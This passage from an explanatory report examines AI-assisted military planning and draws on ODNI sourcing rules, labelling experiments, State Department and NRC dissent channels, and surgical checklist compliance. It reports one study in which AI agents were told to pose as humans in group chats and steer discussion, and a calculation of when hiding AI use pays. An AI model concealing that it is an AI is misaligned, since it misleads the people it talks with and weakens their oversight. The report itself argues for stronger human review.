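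ODNI followed with Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, on 22 January 2015. It requires analysts to list their sources in numbered endnotes, cite the most original source that has the information, and describe its quality, including its age. They must also keep a record of sources that might disappear, such as a chat transcript, for at least a year. The directive predates today's chatbots, but the record-keeping rule would fit a planner's exchange with one.

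Neither directive mentions AI. Federal News Network reports that ODNI covered it in another standard, ICS 206-01, signed on 2 December 2024, which applies to publicly and commercially available information. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide for practitioners, the standard treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts have to cite details such as the model, version, prompt and settings, because changing any of them can change the answer. A sample citation in Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a software vendor's guide, includes the platform's name and the whole prompt.

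All three documents govern intelligence work, so a plans officer who recommends a crossing does not have to follow them. They still show that the government has worked out what a useful label contains.

### What labels do to readers

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the readers who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. But the labels did not significantly change how far readers' views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

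The experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. If the messages were sound, readers had no reason to be less persuaded because a machine wrote them. The staff also needs somebody to check the plan, which the experiment didn't measure. Still, the label informed readers without changing what they thought, and it seems optimistic to expect that a colonel who reads "AI-generated" will go looking for the road report.

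Other experiments have found that labels do make readers more sceptical. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI than when the same arguments were labelled as written by a human, especially a human expert. In another, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

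Being more skeptical of everything with an AI label would not help the brigade much either. The colonel needs to doubt one claim, that the northern road can carry the bridge trucks, but general skepticism would also lead the colonel to doubt the tool's sound timings and its good ideas for the artillery.

Labels matter in a different way when AI agents join the discussion. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three for ten-minute text chats about a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a film plot. Of these people, 627 had at least one AI in their group. The researchers did not tell them this, and instructed the AIs to hide that they were AIs and to write casually, with occasional small mistakes.

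Participants had limited ability to spot the AIs. Those whose AI teammates kept challenging the group felt less psychologically safe (less sure that they could speak up without being punished) and had worse discussions. AI teammates that encouraged the group improved the discussion but made no difference to psychological safety. Both effects held after Yan and colleagues controlled for how well each person detected the AIs.

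Yan and colleagues told none of the groups about the AIs, so their experiment can't show that a label would have weakened these effects. Labelling every message from an agent in a headquarters chat would still let staff see how many colleagues disagree with them. If four messages favour the northern site and two come from agents running on the same model, the logistics officer faces two colleagues and a tool, which is less daunting than four colleagues.

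### A reason to leave the label off

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments on what happens to people who admit using AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants and covered tasks from communications and analytics to art, and roles including supervisors and subordinates. People placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI, according to the University of Arizona's summary, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

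Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. This effect was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. However, people were trusted even less when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

A planner who cared only about reputation could weigh the two. If disclosure costs an amount of trust *D*, exposure costs *E*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, hiding is cheaper on average when

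*q* × *E* < *D*

If being exposed for hiding AI use harms a planner twice as much as disclosing it, the planner is better off, on average, hiding it whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. The chance is probably that low for a paragraph the planner has reworded. The Army's stored prompts raise it only if somebody looks at them, and they don't include anything from a chatbot on the planner's own phone.

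The penalty may be smaller in a headquarters. A colonel knows the plans officer's earlier work and may have told the staff to use the tool, and the Army and Marine Corps both discourage commands from banning it. According to the University of Arizona's account of the research, nobody yet knows whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. But a captain's career depends on the trust of one or two superiors, so even a small penalty could lead the captain to leave the label off a slide.

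Commanders can reduce the temptation to hide AI use by having the planning tool fill in its own label from stored records, so that officers don't have to disclose it themselves. Every option, including those people wrote by hand, could also carry a label listing its sources and unchecked assumptions. A label would then no longer single out the officer who used AI, and the logistics officer's southern plan would be open to the same questions as the tool's northern one.

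### A fuller label on the river-crossing slide

The tag "AI-generated" also carries very little information. The Army's rule covers documents that AI helped with "in part", so the same tag belongs on a slide where the tool corrected the grammar and on one where it picked the site. If AI has helped with every slide the colonel sees, the tag can't show which courses of action the tool chose, just as an objection reveals little if the officer was ordered to oppose every plan.

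A more useful label would borrow from the intelligence rules. In the brigade it might look like this:

| Line on the label | Entry for the northern crossing | What the logistics officer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The brigade's planning tool, with its version | Compare it with the labels on other sections' notes, and show that three sections in favour all relied on one tool |
| Data | Division's order, the map, last spring's route survey | Point out that the current road report is missing |
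| Request | "Find the fastest crossing for two battalions" | Argue that the colonel also needs the bridge to arrive |
| Human changes | The plans officer cut the bridge trucks' travel time from five hours to three | Ask the plans officer for the reason |
| Unchecked assumptions | The northern road can carry the bridge trucks | Offer to check, and ask the colonel to wait for the answer |
| Disagreement | The logistics officer prefers the south because of the road | Answer questions about an objection the colonel has already read |

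Each line lets a dissenter make a narrower objection than "I don't trust the AI". A captain can tell a colonel that a document is missing without seeming to attack the plan or the person who presents it. The last line also shows the disagreement to the person who decides, even if the captain loses the nerve to raise it in the meeting.

The label should list the sections that have checked the option instead of stating "no disagreement", which could mean either that every section has looked at the plan and accepts it or that nobody asked them. The colonel can then see whether logistics has checked the option.

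If a label has room for only two lines, they should state the unchecked assumptions and the disagreement. The model's name is the least useful line to most dissenters, since few officers know how one version differs from another. In urgent cases, including unit-level military operations, Directive 206 allows analysts to issue a report without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. A brigade planning a river crossing will have crossed long before then, so its staff should write those two lines first and add the others if there is time.

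The experiments described above tested labels that named an author, so their results may not apply to labels that list data and assumptions. Readers might skip a six-line label as easily as an author's name. To prevent this, the officer presenting the option could read the unchecked assumptions aloud, much as Denzel wants planners to brief where each AI framing fails. The colonel could then ask the responsible section to respond before anyone discusses the site. Even then, because the label comes with a finished recommendation, it can prompt officers to check the recommendation but can't replace a judgment they never formed themselves.

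### When many people edit the text

By the time a plan reaches the colonel, the plans officer may have rewritten the AI tool's draft, the executive officer may have shortened it, and the operations officer may have pasted it into a slide. Nobody has set out to hide the author, as happened with the relay in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but authorship is now hard to trace.

Wording is a poor guide to who made a choice. At Fort Polk, the model may have written most of the sentences in the draft order, but the plans officer had dictated the plan. Suppose instead that a tool picks the northern site and a captain rewrites every sentence. Labelling by wording would mark the Fort Polk order and leave the captain's text unmarked, although it is in the captain's text that the staff has adopted the machine's judgment. The label should therefore record who or what chose the site, the timings and the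 forces, not who worded the text.

A label in a slide's footer can also be lost in copying, for example when the division pastes the brigade's northern option into its own briefing. The intelligence standard on open sources addresses a similar problem, when a commercial provider resells someone else's data. Pangea Research explains that the citation then has to give the original owner, where the data is held and any changes made along the way. The division could likewise cite the brigade's slide and list its own changes.

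It is enough to track the assumptions, each with the name of the officer who checked it and the date, because a record of every edit would be too long for anyone to read. A check should lapse when somebody changes what it covered. For example, if the logistics officer confirms that the northern road will carry the bridge trucks and the engineers later switch to a heavier bridge, the line about the road should go back to "unchecked" until the logistics officer looks again.

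## A formal channel for dissent at the State Department since 1971

The colonel can see from the label on the river-crossing slide that the logistics officer disagrees, but nobody has to reply. Since the early 1970s, the US State Department has had a procedure that requires a reply. Through its Dissent Channel, a junior diplomat can write directly to the secretary of state about a policy, and a senior office must send back a reasoned answer. The channel is good at getting a disagreement to the top, but it is much harder to find cases in which a message clearly changed a policy.

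### How protest over Cambodia led to the channel

In spring 1970, President Nixon sent American troops into Cambodia, widening the Vietnam War. State Department employees signed a letter of protest to Secretary of State William Rogers. Gurman (2011), in *Dissent in the Kissinger Era*, counts 20 signers, all Foreign Service officers (career diplomats), while Harry Kopp, a former diplomat, counts about 250 employees, 50 of them officers. The letter leaked to the press. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, report that Nixon phoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers, but the department did not fire them.

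Younger diplomats also complained that their superiors in Vietnam rewrote bad news. Kopp quotes Lars Hydle, who served at the Saigon embassy in 1967 and recalled that his superiors changed reports to make the South Vietnamese government look better. They warned him that the press might get hold of negative reports.

In February 1971 the department announced that officers who disagreed with a report or recommendation were free to submit a dissenting statement. It didn't say who would receive the statement or whether anyone had to answer. In April, staff at the American consulate in Dhaka, then in East Pakistan, used the new freedom to send a cable urging Washington to act against the Pakistani army's killing of Bengalis. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed it. Neither he nor Secretary of State William Rogers knew that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was using Pakistan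 as a go-between in secret contacts with China. American policy stayed the same, and the department recalled Blood, whose career never recovered. Writers often call his telegram the first Dissent Channel message, although the channel did not yet have a name or a procedure.

In a cable of 4 November 1971, the department told embassies how to submit a dissent and stressed that dissent should stay in-house, at least at first. The head of the Open Forum, a group of younger officers who brought new ideas into policy debates, objected that nobody was required to act on the messages. On 15 December Rogers put the department's policy planning office in charge, in a memorandum that the National Archives' *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State* (2017) includes among the channel's founding documents. The department formally launched the channel in April 1972.

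### What the rules promise

The Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's rulebook, devotes a section to the channel. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) gives the rules as they stood that year:

- Any American employee of the department or its sister agencies may write, but contractors, retired staff and foreign employees may not.
- The message must concern a substantive question of foreign policy that the writer could not raise fully and in time through normal channels. Complaints of lawbreaking or waste go to the inspector general.
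- Writers do not need anyone's approval. An ambassador who receives a message must send it on promptly, and doing so does not imply agreement.
- The policy planning office immediately gives copies to the secretary and a few other senior officials. It acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.
- Supervisors may not hold a message against its writer in a performance evaluation. Anyone who retaliates, or reveals who wrote a message, faces discipline that can include dismissal.

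The channel is confidential but not anonymous. Each message begins with the writer's name and post, so senior officials can ask the writer questions. The writer still has to trust the officials who know the name.

### How often diplomats use it

Published counts of the messages vary widely. Kopp gives an average of about ten a year, and the Foreign Service Journal (2011) reports more than 250 in the first three decades. Another figure, 123 for the first four decades, must be too low, because the journal counts 75 messages in President Carter's four years alone and another 106 from 1994 to 2010. The figure of 123 seems to come from the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, an article that described the channel as dying 13 years after it began. Later writers apparently applied its total to a much longer period.

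Berndt and Holzer's count is probably the best, because it is based on the department's own files. They report 404 messages in its retired files and an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The journal's figures imply a little over 300 by 2010, so either about 100 more arrived over the next seven years or the earlier count missed some. Diplomats sent 14 in 2010, so 100 in seven years is possible.

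Use of the channel has depended heavily on who was in charge. Diplomats sent a record 33 messages in 1977, though one especially active writer accounts for some of the increase in those years. They sent only five in 1982, when many thought the Reagan administration did not want to hear from them. Government Executive's *Decades of Dissent* (2003) reported four in February and March of that year, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, and the journal's total for all of 2003 is seven.

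Even nine messages a year is very few for the Foreign Service, which had about 17,000 members until 2025. That is one message a year for every 1,900 people. At that rate, a brigade staff of 100 would produce a formal objection about once every 19 years. Berndt and Holzer say most disagreement at the department happens in meetings, memos and ordinary cables, and the channel is for people who have tried those. That is reasonable for foreign policy, but a brigade needs something that officers will use in ordinary planning.

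### A message from Belgrade and one about Zaire

In 2018 the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published dozens of old messages it had obtained through freedom of information requests. One of them, the State Department's *Dissent Message* of September 1974, came from a diplomat at the embassy in Belgrade who had just spent six months reporting from South Vietnam. He argued that the reports reaching Washington were too distorted for the department to base policy on.

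He cited a March 1974 mortar attack on a school in the town of Cai Lay. A demonstration had ended the investigation, and he had drafted a report saying he strongly suspected local South Vietnamese officials of allowing or even planning the demonstration. The consulate softened the passage and the embassy in Saigon deleted it. Some weeks later the embassy told Washington that the South Vietnamese had spared no effort to make the investigation succeed. On another occasion he had to describe an attack by a whole South Vietnamese division as "intensified action", because the truth might have looked like a breach of the ceasefire. He added that senior officers accepted optimistic reports at face value but demanded careful documentation for unfavourable ones.

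He asked for a panel of officers, including junior ones, to investigate reporting from Vietnam at once. After consulting other officials, the policy planning office refused. It said that policymakers also had press coverage, visitors' accounts and reporting that he could not see in the field, and that it saw no need for a special panel because the inspector general could already look into such matters.

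The channel got his complaint about the Saigon embassy to Washington without Saigon being able to edit it, and it got him an answer. But he couldn't check the main argument in that answer, because it rested on information he wasn't allowed to see. The logistics officer would be in the same position if the plans section replied that the AI tool had already taken the road into account, without pointing to the data line on the label.

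The second message, from June 1978, concerned Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An embassy political counsellor argued that President Mobutu would sabotage any reform that threatened his power or income, and that somebody would eventually overthrow him. The counsellor recommended working with Belgium and France to remove him or, if they refused, reducing the American presence so that the United States could be on good terms with his successor.

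Berndt and Holzer count the messages on Zaire among those that look prescient. The counsellor was right about the corruption, but Mobutu held on until 1997, and Washington backed him for most of that time. A prediction that something will happen "sooner or later" is hard to use, and a secretary of state could accept everything in the message and still decide to wait. The most useful thing about the message is that it gives a preferred option and a fallback. A logistics officer who proposes the southern crossing helps the colonel more than one who only objects to the north.

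### One message credited with changing policy

In 1992 several diplomats used the channel to protest the United States' failure to act against the genocide in Bosnia. Neal Katyal, a law professor, has credited their message with helping to bring about the Dayton Accords, which ended the war. The message probably did help keep the department debating whether to act. But the accords came three years later, under a different president, after the massacre at Srebrenica and a NATO bombing campaign, so it's hard to say how much the message contributed.

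Supporters of the channel say there are other cases. Berndt and Holzer write that recent messages have led to new policies and adjustments to old ones, but the messages are still classified, so outsiders can't check this. They also argue that a message may change how leaders think about the same problem years later. That is plausible, but the claim is weak because almost any later policy change would seem to confirm it.

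### Does the channel contain dissent?

Gurman argues that the channel has done little to change foreign policy, and that this failure reflects its success at quelling dissent in a way the public could support. Her later article in The Nation, *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, quotes William Macomber, who led the department's reforms. He praised the right to dissent and added, "But we want to keep it in the house." Nixon's administration was trying to stop leaks, and it could also advertise the channel as proof that it welcomed disagreement. Kissinger ignored Thomas Boyatt's prescient 1974 message on Cyprus, yet Boyatt said the channel helped defuse tension.

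The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union and professional body, defends the channel and gives annual awards for constructive dissent. According to another article in The Foreign Service Journal, which AFSA publishes, supervisors cannot stop or alter a message, and some messages have led to changes in policy. Kopp, writing in the same journal, agrees with Gurman that only a handful have had an effect, but he wants dissent to stay confidential because he thinks diplomats who challenge an administration in public will almost certainly lose.

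Both sides could be right, since officials who wanted to contain dissent still built a channel that gets it to the secretary. Johnson's advisers similarly heard George Ball out and escalated the war anyway. Gurman has the stronger case on results. Her argument about motives is less relevant to whether the channel is useful today, because a later secretary can take the messages seriously. Union officials praised the Biden administration's engagement with dissent, according to Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023).

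When a congressional committee asked for Boyatt's message, Kissinger refused, saying that officers had to know their advice would remain private. Confidentiality protected future dissenters, but it also kept Congress from reading a warning that Kissinger had ignored.

### Leaks and reprisals

Leaks have become more common as more people sign each message. In 2016 the press published a draft signed by 51 diplomats who wanted military action in Syria. In January 2017 about 1,000 signed a protest against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries, and the protest leaked before they delivered it. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said they should "either get with the program or they can go". Kopp argues that a message with that many signers turns into a political statement aimed at the public.

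Some diplomats have suffered for using the channel, despite the rules protecting them. In 1994 four diplomats at the embassy in Dublin used it to oppose the ambassador's support for giving the Irish republican leader Gerry Adams a visa. She then gave two of them damaging evaluations. The inspector general's office found clear evidence of retaliation, but its investigation took a year. Gurman reports that the department moved some of the channel's users away from the regions they knew, but dismissed very few and promoted many.

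The protection looked weaker in 2025. In March hundreds of diplomats signed a message against the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency, and expected to file it, according to the Reuters report *Hundreds of US diplomats join letter to Rubio* (Arab News, 2025). AFSA gave an award to the ten officers behind the message. It prompted congressional inquiries, according to the award citation in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), but the administration still closed the agency. One of the ten said that the secretary of state had publicly denied that the cable existed. Another was proud of it "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

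The department has also begun to rate its diplomats on "fidelity". In AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025), a survey of more than 2,100 members, 77% called the new rating a major or moderate concern. AFSA has a stake in the result because the administration had just removed much of the Foreign Service's right to bargain collectively. Members also chose whether to respond. The survey covered working conditions in general, so it can't show whether fewer people now use the channel. But a supervisor could mark a dissenter down for fidelity without mentioning the dissent message, which would make the old rule on evaluations hard to enforce.

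On 29 October 2026 The Steady State (2026), an organisation of former national security officials, asked the State Department's Office of Inspector General to investigate reports that officials had questioned candidates for promotion about how they voted. The department denies the reports, but even if they are false, diplomats who believe them will hesitate to sign a dissent. Under the State Department (2025) manual, embassy staff who cannot agree with a recommendation may still submit a dissenting statement without fear of penalty.

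### A panel at the nuclear regulator

The Belgrade diplomat wanted a panel of officers to examine his evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, offers its staff a similar review. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The responsible manager appoints a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision, and the employee can suggest members. The panel interviews the employee, studies the technical question and writes a report. The manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to a more senior official.

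Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive shaking from newly studied earthquake faults nearby. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed. The plant kept running during that time. Peck got a detailed technical answer from people who had not made the decision he disputed, which the State Department's procedure does not guarantee.

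In a 2020 study of dissent channels at the State Department and five other agencies, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that staff used most of the channels infrequently, often thought them ineffective, and in many cases still feared retaliation. These findings concern use and perception, so they can't show whether the NRC's panels led to better decisions than a reply from the policy planning office would have. But they suggest that adding a panel doesn't by itself make people feel safe.

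The NRC also has a simpler procedure for documents that are still in draft. An employee who worked on one can formally decline to concur and write down why. The objection stays with the draft, and managers have to respond to it in writing before anyone signs. Because the objection comes before the decision, it has a better chance of changing the outcome.

### A recorded non-concurrence for a planning staff

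A reply in 30 working days or a panel that takes months is too slow for a brigade, and can be too slow for diplomats as well. On 13 July 2021, staff at the Kabul embassy used the Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government might collapse. The government fell on 15 August, before the manual's normal range for a reply would have started on 24 August. A secretary can answer sooner, but the rules do not require it.

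Some features would still work in hours if the staff simplified them:

| Feature | At the State Department or NRC | In the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | An ambassador must send the message on without having to agree | The executive officer forwards every objection to the colonel |
| Duty to answer | The policy planning office replies in 30 to 60 working days | The colonel answers before approving a site |
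| Separate review | A panel of people outside the decision studies it | An officer from outside the plans section checks the disputed fact |
| Protection | Evaluations may not count a dissent against its writer | The same rule, with an appeal to the division |
| Record | The objection stays with the draft | The objection stays with the AI-supported recommendation |

The last row matters most. American military staffs already know the idea of non-concurrence, since officers who review a formal staff study mark whether they concur and attach their reasons if they don't. The brigade would apply this to the recommendation that comes out of step 5, when the staff compares its options. For the northern crossing, the logistics officer might write:

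"Logistics does not concur. The northern road cannot carry the bridge trucks, according to this morning's road report. We will concur if the engineers confirm by 1800 that they have strengthened it. Otherwise we recommend the south."

That takes about five minutes. The officer names a checkable fact and what would settle the matter, which the counsellor writing about Mobutu did not do. The officer also risks less than by sending a message to the top of the organisation, because every section head fills in the same form for every plan.

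The form should have no default answer, like the label's list of sections that have checked an option. If an officer hasn't responded, that section's line stays blank, and the colonel can ask about it.

The colonel's answer could be one line, such as "North, accepting the risk, engineers to inspect by 1800." Whoever writes it should not have the AI tool draft it, because the tool could produce a courteous, well-organised answer in seconds and the logistics officer could not tell whether anyone had thought about the road.

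If there is no time for a check, the colonel can approve the northern crossing with the objection still open. The objection should then go out with the order, so that the battalions know the road is in doubt and can send someone to look at it. Afterwards the staff can compare old objections with what happened. If the northern road fails in the way logistics predicted, the colonel has a good reason to read the next non-concurrence more carefully. If the bridge trucks get through, the result is harder to interpret, since the road may have held only because the objection led somebody to strengthen it.

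## How the surgical safety checklist became a ritual in some hospitals

The non-concurrence form protects the logistics officer only as long as the section heads think before they fill it in. They will see the same form with every plan, and after a few months some may sign it out of habit. The colonel couldn't tell this from the signed form. Such box-ticking means completing the recorded part of a procedure without the thinking or discussion its designers wanted.

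The best measurements of box-ticking come from surgery, because thousands of hospitals adopted the same checklist and researchers then watched operations to see how teams used it. Like a military staff, a surgical team brings together specialists of different rank who each know something the others don't. But the evidence applies only partly to military planning, because a surgical team may do the same operation several times a week, while a brigade seldom plans two similar river crossings.

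### Three pauses and what people should say in them

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, describe 19 items that a team goes through aloud at three points:

- **Sign-in**, before the anaesthetic. The patient confirms his or her name, the operation and the part of the body. The nurse and the anaesthetist check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.
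- **Time-out**, just before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the likely blood loss and how long the operation should take. The anaesthetist raises any worries about this patient, and the nurses report on sterility and equipment.
- **Sign-out**, before the patient leaves the room. The nurse confirms that no sponge, needle or instrument is missing. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse then say what concerns them about the patient's recovery.

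Some checklist items are procedural checks, such as counting sponges, which one person can do in silence. Others are conversation prompts, such as the surgeon's forecast of blood loss, which work only if somebody listens. The prompts are closer to what a planning staff needs. They give a nurse who knows that equipment is missing a chance to say so while the surgeon can still wait.

### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

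Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. None of the hospitals had previously held formal team briefings.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the conversations. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Better antibiotic timing could account for much of that drop. At one of the richer hospitals, teams already completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients and did no better with the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations may have helped there, but so may chance or the attention that comes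 with being in a study. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held the introductions and briefings.

Governments promoted surgical checklists before researchers had explained their effects. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. A separate analysis of children's operations in the province found complication rates of 4.08% before and 4.12% after.

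The checklist may have had a modest benefit in Ontario, since the margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range does not include the near-halving at the eight hospitals.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that Ontario's teams were not really using the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted that figure in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). His view fits evidence from a Dutch hospital, where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites the finding that full completion was associated with less than half the odds of death, while partial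 completion made no clear difference. However, Urbach and colleagues think much of that contrast comes from which patients got the full checklist. A team rushing a bleeding patient into surgery will probably skip items, and that patient is also more likely to die.

The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It compared outcomes before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, and people tend to work better when they know researchers are watching. Journals are also more likely to publish a hospital's success than its failure.

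Ontario may have had less to gain from the checklist. Urbach told the Canadian health magazine Healthy Debate (2015) that he had not been sure a large improvement was realistic given how good surgical care already was. In the richer half of the eight hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The last possibility is poor measurement. Urbach and colleagues counted complications using administrative records, which miss many of them. They found a rate below 4%, compared with 11% when trained staff collected the data in the eight hospitals, though Ontario's figure also includes day surgery. Records of deaths are much more reliable, so poor measurement can't explain why deaths hardly changed.

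Haugen (2015) tested the checklist more rigorously in a randomised trial in Norway. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals started using it one after another, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison, a design called a stepped wedge. Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4%. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. The trial randomised only five specialties, and staff knew when they had started using the checklist.

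Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, reanalyzed the same trial to test whether the benefit came from using the checklist well. When teams carried out all three parts, more patients got antibiotics before the first cut and fewer developed infections. This comparison was not randomized, and careful teams may do other things well too. Still, the evidence from Norway and Ontario together suggests that the checklist can prevent harm, but that an order to report its use is not enough by itself.

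### Recorded use and observed use

Several researchers have compared checklist records with what happened in the operating room. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched operations at a children's hospital whose records showed the checklist completed every time. Salgado, Barber and Danic used audio recorders. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital.

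| Study | What the records showed | What observers or recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Teams completed the checklist in every operation | Teams typically did about 4 of 13 items |
| Salgado and colleagues | 97.6% use | 73.6% use as designed |
| Møller and colleagues | Teams did 89% of items | Teams did 47% of items |

In Copenhagen the checklist appears only on a computer screen, where one nurse ticks the items. The typical time-out had eight items and took about 42 seconds. Sign-outs appear in the records for 93% of operations but on video for 80%. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so staff may have done some of the missing checks in silence. Silence matters less for an allergy, which the anaesthetist may have read in the notes, than for the surgeon's warning about a difficult step.

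Almost everywhere, teams skip the sign-out more often than any other part of the checklist. *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist*, by Vogts, Hannam and colleagues, reports 99 sign-ins, 94 time-outs and two sign-outs in 100 operations observed at a New Zealand hospital. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports that observers at five British hospitals saw teams attempt a sign-out in 26 of 294 operations.

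Recent studies show that the problem persists. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, a 2026 survey in Zhongshan, China, found that staff scored 76% on a test of what a time-out requires but carried it out only 45% of the time. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2026 audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. Leaving the forms blank was at least more honest than the ticking in Copenhagen.

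### How a check turns into a ritual

Box-ticking often starts with a mandate. Of Ontario's 101 hospitals, 37 began using a checklist in April 2010 alone, shortly before public reporting started. Teams that adopt a procedure to meet a deadline may care little about its purpose. But hospitals that had started earlier did no better than the others, so enthusiasm alone can't explain the results.

The audit then rewards ticking the box, whether or not the team did the checks. Ontario's hospitals had to publish the share of operations in which a team used a checklist, and typically a nurse decided whether it was complete. Ticking the box took a second, while leaving it blank in effect reported a senior colleague and could start an argument with the surgeon, so it isn't surprising that nearly every box was ticked.

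Senior staff also become less involved. The whole team was present at 77% of the time-outs the British observers saw, and took an active part in 73%. If the surgeon is scrubbing in or on the phone, nobody who could change the operation hears the nurse's concern.

Most checklist items never change what anyone does. Surgeons so rarely operate on the wrong patient that most teams could confirm the patient's name for a whole career without catching a mistake. People gradually stop listening to the answer. Worse, they may also stop listening to the few answers that differ each time, such as the anaesthetist's worries about the patient.

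*Comparing compliance* suggests that teams skip sign-out because it isn't tied to a specific event. The other pauses come before the anaesthetic and the first cut, but the end of an operation is vague, and by then the surgeon may have left. In that study, the form was in the patient's chart 93% of the time and fully complete 22% of the time, and staff used it less at night.

### Where the checklist worked

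The British observers found that active participation ranged from 15% of time-outs at one hospital to 93% at another. Surgical specialty made no difference to how often teams tried a time-out, so the hospital seems to matter more than the type of surgery.

Observers watched 207 operations at ten South Carolina hospitals and found that few teams completed most of the checklist. OR Manager, a trade magazine, reports that teams with better teamwork and more support from the surgeon got through more of the conversation prompts, but not more of the procedural checks. A report on the South Carolina work published by AHRQ (2024), the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, also links good teamwork and surgeons' support to better use of the checklist. In a military headquarters, staff will tick off the mechanical items whether or not the colonel cares, so a high completion rate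 is little evidence that they are talking to each other.

A 2017 study, which shared several authors with the original eight-hospital study, compared death rates among surgical inpatients in the state. At the fourteen hospitals that had finished a voluntary programme of training and coaching, the rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years. At 44 others it rose slightly, from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals that volunteer and finish may have better management anyway, so the checklist probably explains only part of the difference.

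Two hospitals improved after changing how they used the checklist. One, a children's hospital, raised the share of operations with proper use from 30% to 96% in two years, according to ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation. Everyone had expected the surgeon to run the checklist, but nobody had said so. The hospital had its staff adapt the list, spelled out what each item meant and put a nurse in charge of it. Rogers, Kao and colleagues (2014) describe the programme in *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*, and some of them had also worked on Levy's study.

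The other, in New Zealand, replaced the paper form with a checklist on the wall and had a different group of specialists lead each pause. Sign-outs rose from 22% of operations to 84%, and the share of sign-in items that teams went through rose from 60% to 92%. With no form to fill in, a team could not appear to have done the check without doing it. But removing the form also removes the record, so a hospital has to observe operations to find out whether the practice lasts.

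### A line that reads "AI output reviewed by a human"

If the division ordered its brigades to print this line, with a signature, on every plan that an AI tool helped to write, it would repeat almost everything that went wrong with the checklist. The division would count how many plans carried the line, and the figure would soon reach 100%. A busy executive officer would pass the signing to a lieutenant, perhaps the one who ran the tool. Since most AI plans would be sound, the early signatures would change nothing, and signers would soon spend only seconds on each plan.

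Critics of military AI already worry that human approval can become a ritual. At a congressional hearing on AI and human rights in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She asked whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. She was talking mainly about strikes, where people may have minutes. A planning staff has hours, which is enough time for a real review, but they may still approve a recommendation without one.

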